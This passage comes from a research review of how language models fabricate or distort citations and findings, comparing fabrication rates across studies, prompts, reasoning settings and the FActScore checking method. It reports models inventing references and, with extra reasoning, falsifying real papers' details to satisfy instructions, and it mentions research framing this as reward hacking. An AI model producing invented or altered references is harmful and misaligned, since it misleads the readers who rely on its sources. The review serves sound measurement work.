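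Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used a language model with live web search to check whether references existed. During data collection the searches began to fail, and the model classed real works as fabricated because it could not confirm them. Naboulsi therefore treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

### Twenty-six models on biomedical passages

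Topaz and colleagues tested models that eight developers released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked each model to supply it, with title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number or a DOI (the identifier that publishers register for a paper). They ran the tests in April and July 2026 without web search, so the models answered from memory.

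| Class | Rule | Share of 24,518 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Title matches a real paper, and at least one identifier leads to it | 30.9% |
| Partial match | Title matches a real paper, but no identifier leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | Title matches no paper in four indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | Model refuses to supply a reference | 1.7% |

A verifiable reference could still have the wrong authors, journal or year. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field. Roughly 28%, counting the partial matches, therefore named a real paper but got at least one detail wrong.

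The choice of passages may have raised the fabrication rate. In 50 of the 69, the removed reference was itself a fabrication that the team had found in the published literature, and they wanted to know whether models would also fabricate a reference for the same text. The models often did, but seldom produced the same reference, and their titles had a mean similarity of only 0.34 to the published fabrications. Some of these passages may make claims that no real paper supports, which would make it harder to find a real reference for them than for ordinary text. The team reweighted each model's results to the planned mix of 50 and 19, and little changed. But most passages in that mix are still ones whose original reference was fabricated, so the reweighting doesn't show what the rate would be on ordinary passages.

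The average also depends on which models it includes. Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral, fabricated 98.4% of its references and produced no verifiable ones. Wherever a developer had models of several sizes in the test, the smallest had the lowest share of verifiable references. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout the share was 2.2%, and for the larger Llama 4 Maverick it was 36.5%. Whether a company had published a model's parameters made less difference. DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters are public, fabricated 33.6% of its references, a lower share than 10 of the 15 proprietary models did.

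The five models first released in 2026 did better as a group, with 35.3% of responses fabricated and 31.8% correct in every field. Topaz and colleagues caution that newer models may have an advantage because their training data extend later.

### Real papers with invented co-authors

In verifiable references, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and made up the rest. This makes sense if models learn much of what they know about a paper from other papers that cite it, because running text often names only the first author, followed by "et al."

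The models differed far more in naming authors than in naming real papers:

| Model | Verifiable, of all responses | Authors right, of verifiable references | Every field right, of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well at citing papers that exist, but most of Sonnet 4.5's author lists contained errors, compared with only about a fifth of Opus 4.6's. The difference is much too large to be sampling error, since the 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct author lists are 68% to 88% for Opus 4.6 and 19% to 39% for Sonnet 4.5.

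Part of it could come from how many authors a model lists, however. Topaz and colleagues accepted a list that stopped early with "et al." as long as the names it gave were right and in order, so a model that lists only one author has fewer chances to make a mistake than one that lists eight.

Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain. The study has thousands of responses but only 69 passages, and answers about the same passage tend to succeed or fail together. The intervals for fully correct references overlap, at 42% to 67% for Opus 4.6 and 39% to 57% for GPT-5.5.

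These classes also understate how hard it was to produce a correct identifier, because a reference counted as verifiable if either its DOI or its PubMed number was correct. When the team accepted only PubMed numbers, the verifiable share fell from 30.9% to 18.0%. The fabrication rate stayed at 55.4% because it depends only on titles.

### All responses, or only those with a reference?

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses. It also declined 52.1% of the time, saying that it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic details. It gave a reference in only 47.9% of responses, so the rate among those is 10.2 ÷ 47.9, or 21.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated more of its total responses, 13.0%, but it declined fewer than 3%, so its rate hardly changes. For every 1,000 requests, the results work out as follows:

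| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 521 | Fewer than 30 |
| Fabricated reference | 102 | 130 |
| Reference to a real paper | 377 | 840 to 870 |
| Fabrication rate, all responses | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Fabrication rate, responses with a reference | 21.3% | 13.0% to 13.4% |

Whether Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.5 does better depends on whether the rate of false references is calculated over all responses or only over those that contain a reference. The first rate is the chance that a request will produce a false reference, while the second is the chance that a reference the user has just received is false, which is usually what a reader of a reference list needs to know.

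Another way to compare them is to award one point for each real paper and deduct a penalty for each fabricated one. Opus 4.8 produces 28 fewer fabrications per 1,000 requests but at least 463 fewer real papers, so the penalty would have to be about 17 points before Opus 4.8 scored higher. A penalty that large may be reasonable for a reference that goes unchecked into a clinical guideline, but it is excessive for a researcher who looks up every title anyway.

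Abstaining is more useful when a model would otherwise invent a reference, but there is little sign that Opus 4.8 declined mainly in those cases. Opus 4.6 rarely declined, and 77.6% of its responses were verifiable, so it fabricated at most 22.4% of them. Opus 4.8 fabricated 21.3% of the references it gave. If the two models know about the same amount, declining half the requests did little to make Opus 4.8's remaining answers more reliable. The comparison is tentative because Topaz and colleagues did not sample every model and passage equally.

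Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model that declined often, in 14.9% of responses. For the remaining 24 models, the choice of denominator makes almost no difference.

### Thirteen models that were not allowed to decline

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, all released between December 2024 and September 2025, on 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt named a field and a representative paper and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references that were "realistic and credible". The prompt also specified a fixed format and ruled out apologies and empty lists. A model could follow all of these instructions by inventing plausible references.

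The team requested 375,440 references and could extract 331,809 from the output. They left unreadable responses out of the fabrication rate. If a model had explained in ordinary prose why it could not comply, its response would have counted as a formatting failure and been left out too. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate, 14.23%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B the highest, 94.93%. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 21.84% of its references, GPT-5 50.92% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.47%.

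Xu and colleagues turned on both web search and step-by-step reasoning in half of the runs, so these figures are not purely rates from memory. GPT-5 fabricated 42.54% of its references with these settings off and 58.97% with them on, while most of the other models hardly changed. This does not show that search makes references worse, because the team controlled the settings through an outside service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and they warn that this may not have activated the companies' own search tools. The runs with the settings off are the relevant ones for answers from memory, and their fabrication rates range from 14.68% to 95.27%.

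The rates would also be higher if each title counted only once, because the models cited the same famous papers repeatedly while their invented references varied more. When Xu and colleagues repeated a request to DeepSeek-V3.1, on average about 58% of its valid references and 23% of its invalid ones were repeats. Removing the repeats would raise its fabrication rate from 14% to roughly 23%, and GPT-5's from 51% to about 67%. A researcher who asks once will see close to the published rate, but one who keeps asking for more references on the same subject will run out of new real ones sooner than invented ones.

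### ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines

The lowest rate of invented references for a recent model comes from a study of ChatGPT as people ordinarily use it. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into questions and asked for references to support the answers. Five medical students each put all 70 questions to the paid version between February and March 2026. They judged 7.13% of the 2,736 references they received to be fabricated and 49.34% to be correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 responses had no errors in their references.

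ChatGPT could search the web without being asked. Bernstein and colleagues did not control or record when it did so, and they had no comparison with search turned off. The 7.13% is therefore a rate for the whole product, with an unknown mixture of recall and search, and doesn't show how often GPT-5 fabricates references from memory.

The definition of a fabricated reference also differed, as it included real studies missing from PubMed, which would raise the rate. But the students checked each reference against its PubMed record, so they could count a badly wrong title as an error in a real reference rather than as a fabrication. They found mistakes in 30.7% of titles, ranging from minor slips to titles that combined parts of two similar studies. Software with a threshold of 0.90 might have classed many of those references as fabricated, which could have made the rate several times higher.

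### Why the rates cannot be ranked against each other

The two results for GPT-5 show how many things change at once between studies:

| | Computer science benchmark | Orthopaedics study |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Through an outside service | Paid ChatGPT interface |
| Request | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 references on a field, with no option to decline | Support for an answer about treatment, with no fixed number |
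| Web search | Requested in half of the runs | Available, use not recorded |
| Counted as fabricated | No sufficiently similar title found | No such study, study not in PubMed, or PubMed number without a study |
| Fabrication rate | 50.92% | 7.13% |

Neither study shows how much of the gap comes from search, the request or the definition. Subject matter probably also contributes. In the computer science benchmark, the average fabrication rate across models ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries, with the same prompt and lookup. The rate also rose with the publication date the model gave, from 27.6% for references dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. A study that asks for recent papers should therefore find more fabrication than one that accepts older ones.

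Three teams tested GPT-3.5 in spring 2023 and counted how many of its references were fabricated. Walters and Wilder found 55%, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found 47%, and Suppadungsuk, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Validity of ChatGPT in Identifying Relevant Nephrology Literature*, found 31% of 610 references. But Suppadungsuk and colleagues called a reference fabricated only if every part of it was false, and they put another 7% in a separate class for incomplete references.

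Suppadungsuk and colleagues also found a higher share of fully correct references, at 20% against 7% for Bhattacharyya and colleagues. This comparison isn't fair either, because Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked for a PubMed number with each reference, and the number was wrong in 93% of cases. Suppadungsuk and colleagues asked for a link instead, so a wrong PubMed number couldn't count against the model.

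The rate of fabricated references can vary as much between topics as between studies. In papers that Bhattacharyya and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write on the same day, 66% of the references on healthcare disparities were fabricated, compared with 34% of those on recent advances.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often models invent references. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, medicine and computational science to 12 models with public parameters and varied only the prompt. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models with post-training but not in base models, and the effect differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Longer answers did not explain all of the increase. Asking for citations raised fabrication more than asking for an equally long answer did, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the analysis planned in advance.

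All of these experiments use prompts that explicitly request references, and most specify the details to include. Their rates may therefore be higher than those a researcher would see after asking an ordinary question and getting a reference or two with the answer. A comparison within one study, such as Opus 4.6 against Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-3.5 against GPT-4, avoids most of these problems because the passages, prompts and lookup are the same. The 2023 rate of 55% and the 2026 rate of 55.4% come from different studies, so they do not show that nothing has improved.

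### The newest models

Repeating an old experiment on new models is a better way to measure change. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models. This was part of a project that revisited 50 published findings with 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They report that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a reference, though some other models still did. They class the original finding as "expired", meaning that, on the trend across models, the effect has shrunk to a fifth or less of its original size. A rate of 55% would have to fall to 11% or less.

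This is the best evidence of real progress, because the prompts did not change, but it concerns the topics on which models should do best. Walters and Wilder had deliberately imitated general student essays, and a model that can reliably name five books and articles about Brexit may still invent papers on a rare metabolic disorder. Topaz and colleagues' biomedical passages are closer to a specialist's question, but the newest model they tested dates from May 2026.

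For models released in October and November 2026, the closest available test involves laws instead of papers. In *NitiBench+* (2026), models answered Thai legal questions from memory and cited sections of statutes. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, Claude Fable 5.2 one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Carbon three of 3,995. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2% of the sections they cited.

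These rates are very low, but a made-up section number can easily match a real section, whereas a made-up title almost never matches a real paper. If a statute has 1,000 numbered sections, any number from 1 to 1,000 is a real section, even if the model picked it at random and it has nothing to do with the question. The test still separates strong models from weak ones. GLM 5.3 Flash, a smaller model, invented 14.9% of the sections it cited, and a version trained further on legal material invented 11.1%.

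## Controlled comparisons: what makes a reference more likely to be false

Researchers can find out what makes a model more likely to invent or distort a reference by changing one condition at a time within a single study. For example, they can vary how many references they request, or whether they ask for recent ones. But researchers who test commercial models can't control how often a paper appeared in the training text, so to study that effect they have to compare papers that also differ in other ways.

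### Papers with many citations

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five "recent academic papers" on each of 20 topics in computer science, and looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 were to real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 were to papers that did not exist. Niimi used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appeared in the training text, assuming that a much-cited paper also appears often in reference lists, blogs and course pages.

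For 81 of the real papers, Niimi used software to score how similar the generated reference was to the true one, with 1 meaning identical. The score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. The fitted line is:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Each tenfold increase in citations therefore adds about 0.2, so the line rises from 0.53 at 100 citations to 0.94 at 10,000.

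This correlation leaves out the 17 invented references, so it concerns only misdescribed ones. Niimi also scored all 100 references from 0 (invented) to 2 (entirely correct). Those with more than the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245, and the rest averaged 0.725. But an invented paper has no citations, so all 17 must have fallen in the lower group and pulled its average down. Without them, the lower group would average about 1.09, much closer to the upper group's 1.245. These averages imply that 12 of the 49 real papers in the upper group were entirely correct, compared with 3 of the 34 in the lower group.

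Niimi also reports two thresholds. The first, about 90 citations, is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the similarity scores. The second, about 1,200, is the citation count of the least-cited paper with a near-perfect score. Mistakes still occur well above the second threshold, and Niimi's examples include papers with 2,613, 3,143 and 12,218 citations. GPT-4.1 also added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title of a paper on generative adversarial networks that had 19,612 citations, apparently mixing the paper up with surveys of the same subject.

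*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), an earlier report of the experiment, put the thresholds at about 100 and 1,000. Both reports used the same 100 references, so the similar figures are not a replication. The experiment covered only one model and one discipline, with five references per topic, so neither threshold is a safe guide to which references a researcher can leave unchecked.

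Among the 68 partly wrong references, GPT-4.1 was more likely to get the title and first author right for more-cited papers, but whether it got the year right was almost unrelated to citations (a correlation of 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when a topic was most active. The word "recent" in the prompt may also be responsible. In all four misdescribed references that Niimi prints as error cases, the model moved the year forward to 2023.

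Larger studies also find that when models name real papers, those papers tend to be highly cited. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Algaba and colleagues collected 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated from memory for 10,000 papers. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field.

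In these studies the model picks the papers, so they provide little evidence about obscure ones. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) instead had models write reference entries for papers in three chosen groups. They got 92.7% of the details right for popular papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for papers published after training ended. The models could search the web, so these scores depend on both search and memory, but search evidently did not eliminate the differences between the groups.

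### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared subjects within one field. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 references. Two reviews were about major depressive disorder, which is widely known and heavily researched. Two were about binge eating disorder, and two were about body dysmorphic disorder, a much less researched condition in which people are preoccupied with supposed flaws in their appearance. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered only digital treatments. The team searched for all 176 references by hand.

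| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, digital treatments | Fabricated, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

Real references were also less accurate for the least familiar disorder. GPT-4o got every detail right in 64% of them for depression, 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. (The abstract gives 59% for the last, but the results show 10 of 34.)

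Asking for a narrower review had a less consistent effect. Fabrication rose sharply for binge eating disorder but fell for body dysmorphic disorder, and the difference across all three disorders could easily be due to chance. Researchers had run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression but only about a dozen for binge eating disorder. A request for at least 20 references on digital treatments for binge eating disorder may therefore have been hard to meet with real, relevant papers, even if the model could recall all of them.

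The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are. They treat the 176 references as independent, but the references came from only six texts, with one output per prompt. References in the same text may share errors, and a second run could have given quite different rates. The gap between depression and the other two disorders is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment can't show whether familiarity or some other difference between the disorders caused it.

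Rates also vary between disciplines. M. Z. Naser's audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, covered 69,557 references from ten models. The share that failed verification was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes these differences to training data, since AI researchers post their papers freely online while structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals. That is plausible, but the disciplines also differ in how they write titles and how well the indexes cover their papers.

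### Requests for recent papers

Xu and colleagues found that references with later stated publication years were much more likely to be fabricated. But the model supplies that year, so the pattern could arise if it tends to give invented references recent dates. Naser avoided this problem by varying the request. For each of 101 topics, one prompt asked for the most important and influential papers, and the other asked for significant recent advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten models did worse when asked for recent work, by between 12 and 24 percentage points.

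The topics were the same, so the wording of the request very probably caused the difference. This doesn't show that a paper's age matters in itself, because a request for recent work excludes the classics, and the remaining papers are cited less often as well as being newer.

Naser reports that 74.1% of references failed verification after a request for recent work and 55.0% after a request for seminal work, yet only 41.7% of all 69,557 references failed. An overall rate can't be lower than the rates of all its parts, so the total must include other references. The most likely source is another condition in the same audit, in which models chose five papers from a list of real ones, which would lower the overall rate. Naser doesn't state how many references the two higher rates cover, but the reported test statistic would fit about 23,000 if the groups were equal in size. The two percentages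 are best treated as evidence of a difference between the requests, not as reliable fabrication rates.

The supplied lists may also distort the ranking of models. GPT-5-mini had the lowest failure rate, at 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 56.8%. But GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references, while most of the others gave more than 6,800. Judging by the study's design, each model received about 600 prompts with a supplied list. If GPT-5-mini chose five papers each time, about 3,000 of its references would have come from those lists, and its failure rate would be a poor measure of how accurately it recalls references from memory.

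The rates also depend heavily on the scoring rule. Naser awards up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and a reference needs 80 to pass. A reference with a real title but the wrong authors and year scores at most 60, so it fails. Lowering the pass mark to 65 reduces the overall failure rate from 41.7% to 17.4%.

### The control in which no model cited anything

As a control, Naser also had the models explain the same topics without asking them for references. The software found no citations in the 3,030 responses. Naser concludes that the models fabricate citations because they are asked for them, not because of an intrinsic tendency.

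The control doesn't support this conclusion, because its instructions and its question both prohibited citing specific papers, authors or references, so it shows only that the models obeyed. Testing whether models cite papers unasked would require a prompt that doesn't mention citations. Naboulsi's experiment, which compared prompts with and without a request for citations, is better evidence that asking for them increases fabrication.

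### Longer lists and citation styles

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected 108,000 references from nine models with public parameters. They asked each model for 5, 10 or 15 references on 50 topics in computer science, in eight citation styles. Software checked every detail against the OpenAlex index, and a second model with web search reviewed the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with the result on 93% of a sample of 200.

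Every model got a smaller share of titles right when asked for more references. The figures in brackets are the average number of correct titles per list, calculated from those shares.

| Model | 5 requested | 10 requested | 15 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.8% (2.3) | 43.4% (4.3) | 40.2% (6.0) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 55.2% (2.8) | 43.1% (4.3) | 34.4% (5.2) |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 52.7% (2.6) | 42.5% (4.3) | 34.1% (5.1) |

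Longer lists contained more real papers, but the gain shrank quickly as the lists grew. Asking Mistral Small for 15 references instead of 10 added less than one correct title on average. The first two references in a list were noticeably more reliable than the rest, and the error rate stayed roughly level from the third onwards. This suggests that the models begin with the papers they recall best.

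Every model got authors wrong more often than any other detail, at every list length. When asked for 15 references, no model got more than 13.3% of author lists right. That percentage is out of all references, including invented papers, whose author lists are always wrong. Qwen2.5-32B got 40.2% of titles and 13.1% of author lists right. If it got authors right only where the title was also right, about a third of its correctly titled references had correct authors.

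Linardon and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since GPT-4o got the author list wrong less often than any other detail, in 15% of real references. But they counted a reference as real only if its title and authors closely matched an existing work. A reference with a real title and badly wrong authors would have counted as fabricated, so the 15% excludes the worst author errors.

Chen and colleagues' DOI result for Qwen2.5-32B looks doubtful. They report that the model got 53.5% of DOIs right, well above its share of correct titles, and take this to mean that it has learned an unusually large number of exact identifiers. But an arbitrary string of characters should be harder to remember than a title. Their software also looked up the DOI first, so it may have accepted some DOIs that belonged to a different paper.

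Citation style made almost no difference to error rates. Across the eight styles, which included APA, Chicago and IEEE, the rates differed by less than four percentage points for every detail, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, Chen and colleagues made the models return each reference as five separate fields whatever the style, so the models never had to write out a full reference in APA or IEEE format. The experiment shows that naming a style in the prompt doesn't matter when the output format is fixed, but it is only weak evidence about references in ordinary text.

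### More reasoning before the answer

Many recent models can produce intermediate text, usually called reasoning, before they answer, and users can often set how much. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) compared the references GPT-5.5 gave at low and high effort, without search. At each setting, the model received the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 1,000 published papers and was asked for 20 relevant references for each paper. From low to high effort, the share of references that software could match to a real paper rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, and the share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. Accuracy improved in every research field.

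This is good evidence that the setting itself helps, because the model, papers and prompt stayed the same. The reason it helps is less clear. Mobini and colleagues point out that at high effort the model may have shifted towards better-known papers, which are easier to recall and to find in an index. If so, the references became less likely to be false without the model recalling any particular paper better. They also examined GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning. At a given effort setting, lists whose summaries contained more cautious remarks or more descriptions of checking were not consistently more accurate, so a reader can't use those remarks to judge a list.

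Reasoning can also make references worse. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for famous journal articles on 25 topics in computer science, where most important work appears at conferences. Each model gave 250 references with reasoning and 250 with little or none.

| | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning |
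|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a conference paper or preprint as such | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Disguised one as a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented the paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |

With reasoning, the models followed the instruction far more often, but they also falsified more references to comply. One reference listed a real conference paper, on a forecasting method called Autoformer, as an IEEE journal article with an invented volume and page numbers. The rise in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini. With reasoning, the number of entirely accurate references rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini.

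The two experiments are compatible. GPT-5.5 could use any relevant paper it remembered, whereas Niimi's prompt excluded most of the papers that the models remembered best, required the models to fill in every field and left no room for explanation. Extra reasoning may help a model choose among the papers it remembers, but when none of them meets the requirements, it may also help the model alter a reference to fit. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't test this explanation directly, and nobody has yet done so.

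Training a model to reason does not necessarily improve its memory for references either. Chen and colleagues tested versions of two Qwen2.5 models that had been further trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. In lists of five references, the smaller model's share of correct titles fell from 39.1% to 22.0%. The larger model's share barely changed, from 45.8% to 45.5%, and its author lists improved. Chen and colleagues conclude that such training degrades recall, which fits the smaller model's results better than the larger one's.

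### How much does frequency explain?

Most of these results would be expected if models reproduce a reference more reliably the more often it appeared in their training data. References to famous papers are more accurate than references to obscure ones, and references on depression are more accurate than those on rarer disorders. Requests for recent work exclude the papers that have had the most time to accumulate citations. Longer lists require a model to go beyond the papers it reproduces best. Author lists, which running text seldom gives in full, are the least accurate part of a reference.

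But no experiment here controlled how often real papers appeared in a model's training text. Miao and Kearns varied frequency, but in small models trained on statements about films. Kandpal and colleagues, cited by Niimi, found that models answer factual questions more accurately when the training text contains more relevant documents. Neither result is about references. To test this directly, researchers could take a model whose training text is public, count how often each paper's title occurs in it, and compare the counts with the model's errors.

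Other explanations remain possible. A computer science paper often exists as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and a model may mix up the versions however often it has seen them. Where few relevant papers exist, a model may be unable to supply a fixed number of references. Frequency alone doesn't explain why the year was unrelated to citations, or why a paper with nearly 20,000 citations was given part of another title. The seen-once bound doesn't explain these results either, and it doesn't predict a threshold at 90 or 1,200 citations.

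### When several models or runs agree

If models reproduce well-known papers consistently but invent a different paper each time, agreement between answers should help to identify real ones. Naser found that 16.5% of titles that only one model named passed verification, compared with 87.4% of those that two models named and 95.6% of those that three or more did. Repeating the prompt to the same model worked nearly as well. Of the titles that appeared in only one of three runs, 28.6% passed, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two.

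Naser describes the first result as a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model. This exaggerates the benefit because the comparison is with titles that no other model named, which are the least reliable part of a model's output. Across all references, 58.3% passed. The results may also be inflated if Naser counted responses to prompts that supplied a list of papers, because models would then sometimes have agreed on a real paper that they had all been given.

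Models can still agree on a false reference, because they learn from overlapping text and can pick up the same mistake. Several models could, for example, repeat the altered AugMix title that Xu and colleagues found in 16 published papers. Models from the same family are even less independent. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of the distinct titles they produced between them, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%. Even when models agree on a title, the authors or year may be wrong, and the paper may not support the statement it is cited for.

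The filter also favours famous papers. Xu and colleagues found that the references which recurred most often across runs were landmarks, such as the papers that introduced U-Net, a network for analysing medical images, and NeRF, a method for reconstructing 3D scenes. A specialist probably knows these already. The filter would discard an obscure but real paper that only one model cites, even though it might be the most useful item on the list.

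## Checking the findings: results and numbers that no study reports

Looking up references shows whether the cited papers exist, but not whether the findings in the model's answer are real. Checking the findings takes a different method and far more work.

### Why a failed search proves little

Indexes such as PubMed list the titles of papers, but no index lists every finding. One clinical trial may report dozens of results, some only in a table or a supplement, and later authors may restate any of them in other words or units. Someone who searches for "the drug cut relapses by a third" may miss the paper that gives the relapse rates as 12% and 18%.

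A search can show that a finding is real by turning up the study, or that it is wrong by turning up a different number. A search that turns up nothing is much weaker evidence that the finding was invented, and it gets weaker the more real findings the search misses. The software that Xu and colleagues used to look up references missed about 2% of the genuine ones. Suppose that a search for findings misses 20% (a figure chosen only for illustration), and that a text has 1,000 references and 1,000 findings, with 5% of each invented. The lookup would fail on the 50 invented references and 19 genuine ones, so 72% of its failures would be inventions, compared with only 21% for the search for findings, which would fail on 50 invented findings and 190 real ones.

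Even references can be hard to verify automatically. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao and Tang (2026) compared four models under five kinds of prompt, and between 36% and 61% of the outcomes remained unresolved. Their audit of 100 citations indicated that many of the unresolved citations were fabricated.

### One statement at a time

The standard way to check the content of a long answer is to break it into small statements and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, worked this out on biographies. They asked three systems for a short biography of each of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and then proceeded as follows:

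1. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. They started from a draft split by a language model and corrected it.
2. Other annotators compared each statement with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant to the question.
3. The team divided the number of supported statements by the number of all statements, and averaged the result over every biography in which the system had not abstained.

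The unit has to be smaller than a sentence because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Marking such a sentence right or wrong misrepresents it. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, points out that a "partly supported" label would be subjective.

| System | Prompts answered | Statements per answer | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26.3 | 42.5% |
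| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 34.7 | 58.3% |
| Perplexity AI (with search) | 90.7% | 40.8 | 71.5% |

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people in the biographies became rarer in training text. Scores also fell towards the end of a biography, and Chen and colleagues later found the same pattern in lists of references. Min and colleagues suggest that scores fall within a biography because the opening facts, such as nationality and profession, are the most common in training text, and because an early mistake leads to later ones.

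Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version in which a language model splits the text into statements and checks each one against retrieved passages. Its estimates of a system's score came within 2% of the human ones. LongFact, a set of questions that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. Its checker, SAFE, uses a language model to rewrite each statement so that it makes sense on its own, then runs Google searches to judge it.

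The share of an answer's claims that are supported measures precision, but not how much the answer covers. A model can raise its score by writing less or by declining hard questions. The LongFact paper therefore combines precision with the number of supported facts in the answer, counted up to the number a reader might want.

### A worked example

The following paragraph is an illustration, and both the drug and the trial are made up:

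*Velotrine blocks orexin receptors in the brain. A 2019 trial compared it with placebo in 180 adults with insomnia. Those who took it fell asleep 22 minutes sooner. The benefit lasted for a year after treatment ended.*

| Statement | What the checker finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Velotrine blocks orexin receptors | A pharmacology textbook says so | Supported |
| A 2019 trial compared it with placebo in adults with insomnia | The trial report | Supported |
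| The trial had 180 participants | The report gives 108 | Contradicted |
| Those who took it fell asleep 22 minutes sooner | The report gives the same figure | Supported |
| The benefit lasted for a year after treatment ended | No study that followed patients for so long | Not found |

Three of the five statements have support, so the score is 60%. But a checker who leaves out the last statement, because no evidence confirms or contradicts it, gets 3 out of 4, or 75%. One who counts only contradictions as errors reports an error rate of 20%. The score also depends on how the paragraph is divided into statements. If the checker splits the second statement into three (the trial took place in 2019, it used a placebo, its participants had insomnia), the score rises to 5 out of 7, or 71%.

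The claim of a lasting benefit is the one most likely to affect what a doctor prescribes, but it counts no more than the claim about the mechanism. It is also the one the evidence can't settle, because the checker has found no follow-up study that reports such a benefit and may suspect that the model invented it, but an unindexed study could exist.

Min and colleagues had the same difficulty with much easier material. They examined 30 of Perplexity's statements that annotators had marked as not supported. Only 13 contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. For another seven, the annotators had read the whole page and found no mention of something it should include if true, such as a film in an actor's list of credits. Three were annotators' mistakes, including a fact about a Romanian journalist that appeared on his newspaper's page but not on his own. The rest were subjective or irrelevant,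 except for one where Wikipedia was wrong.

The method assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a statement, that all statements are equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly satisfy these conditions. Specialised scientific questions often violate all three. Two trials of a drug can produce conflicting results, so one paper may support a statement that another contradicts, and it takes a specialist to decide which to believe.

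### Trials of migraine drugs that never took place

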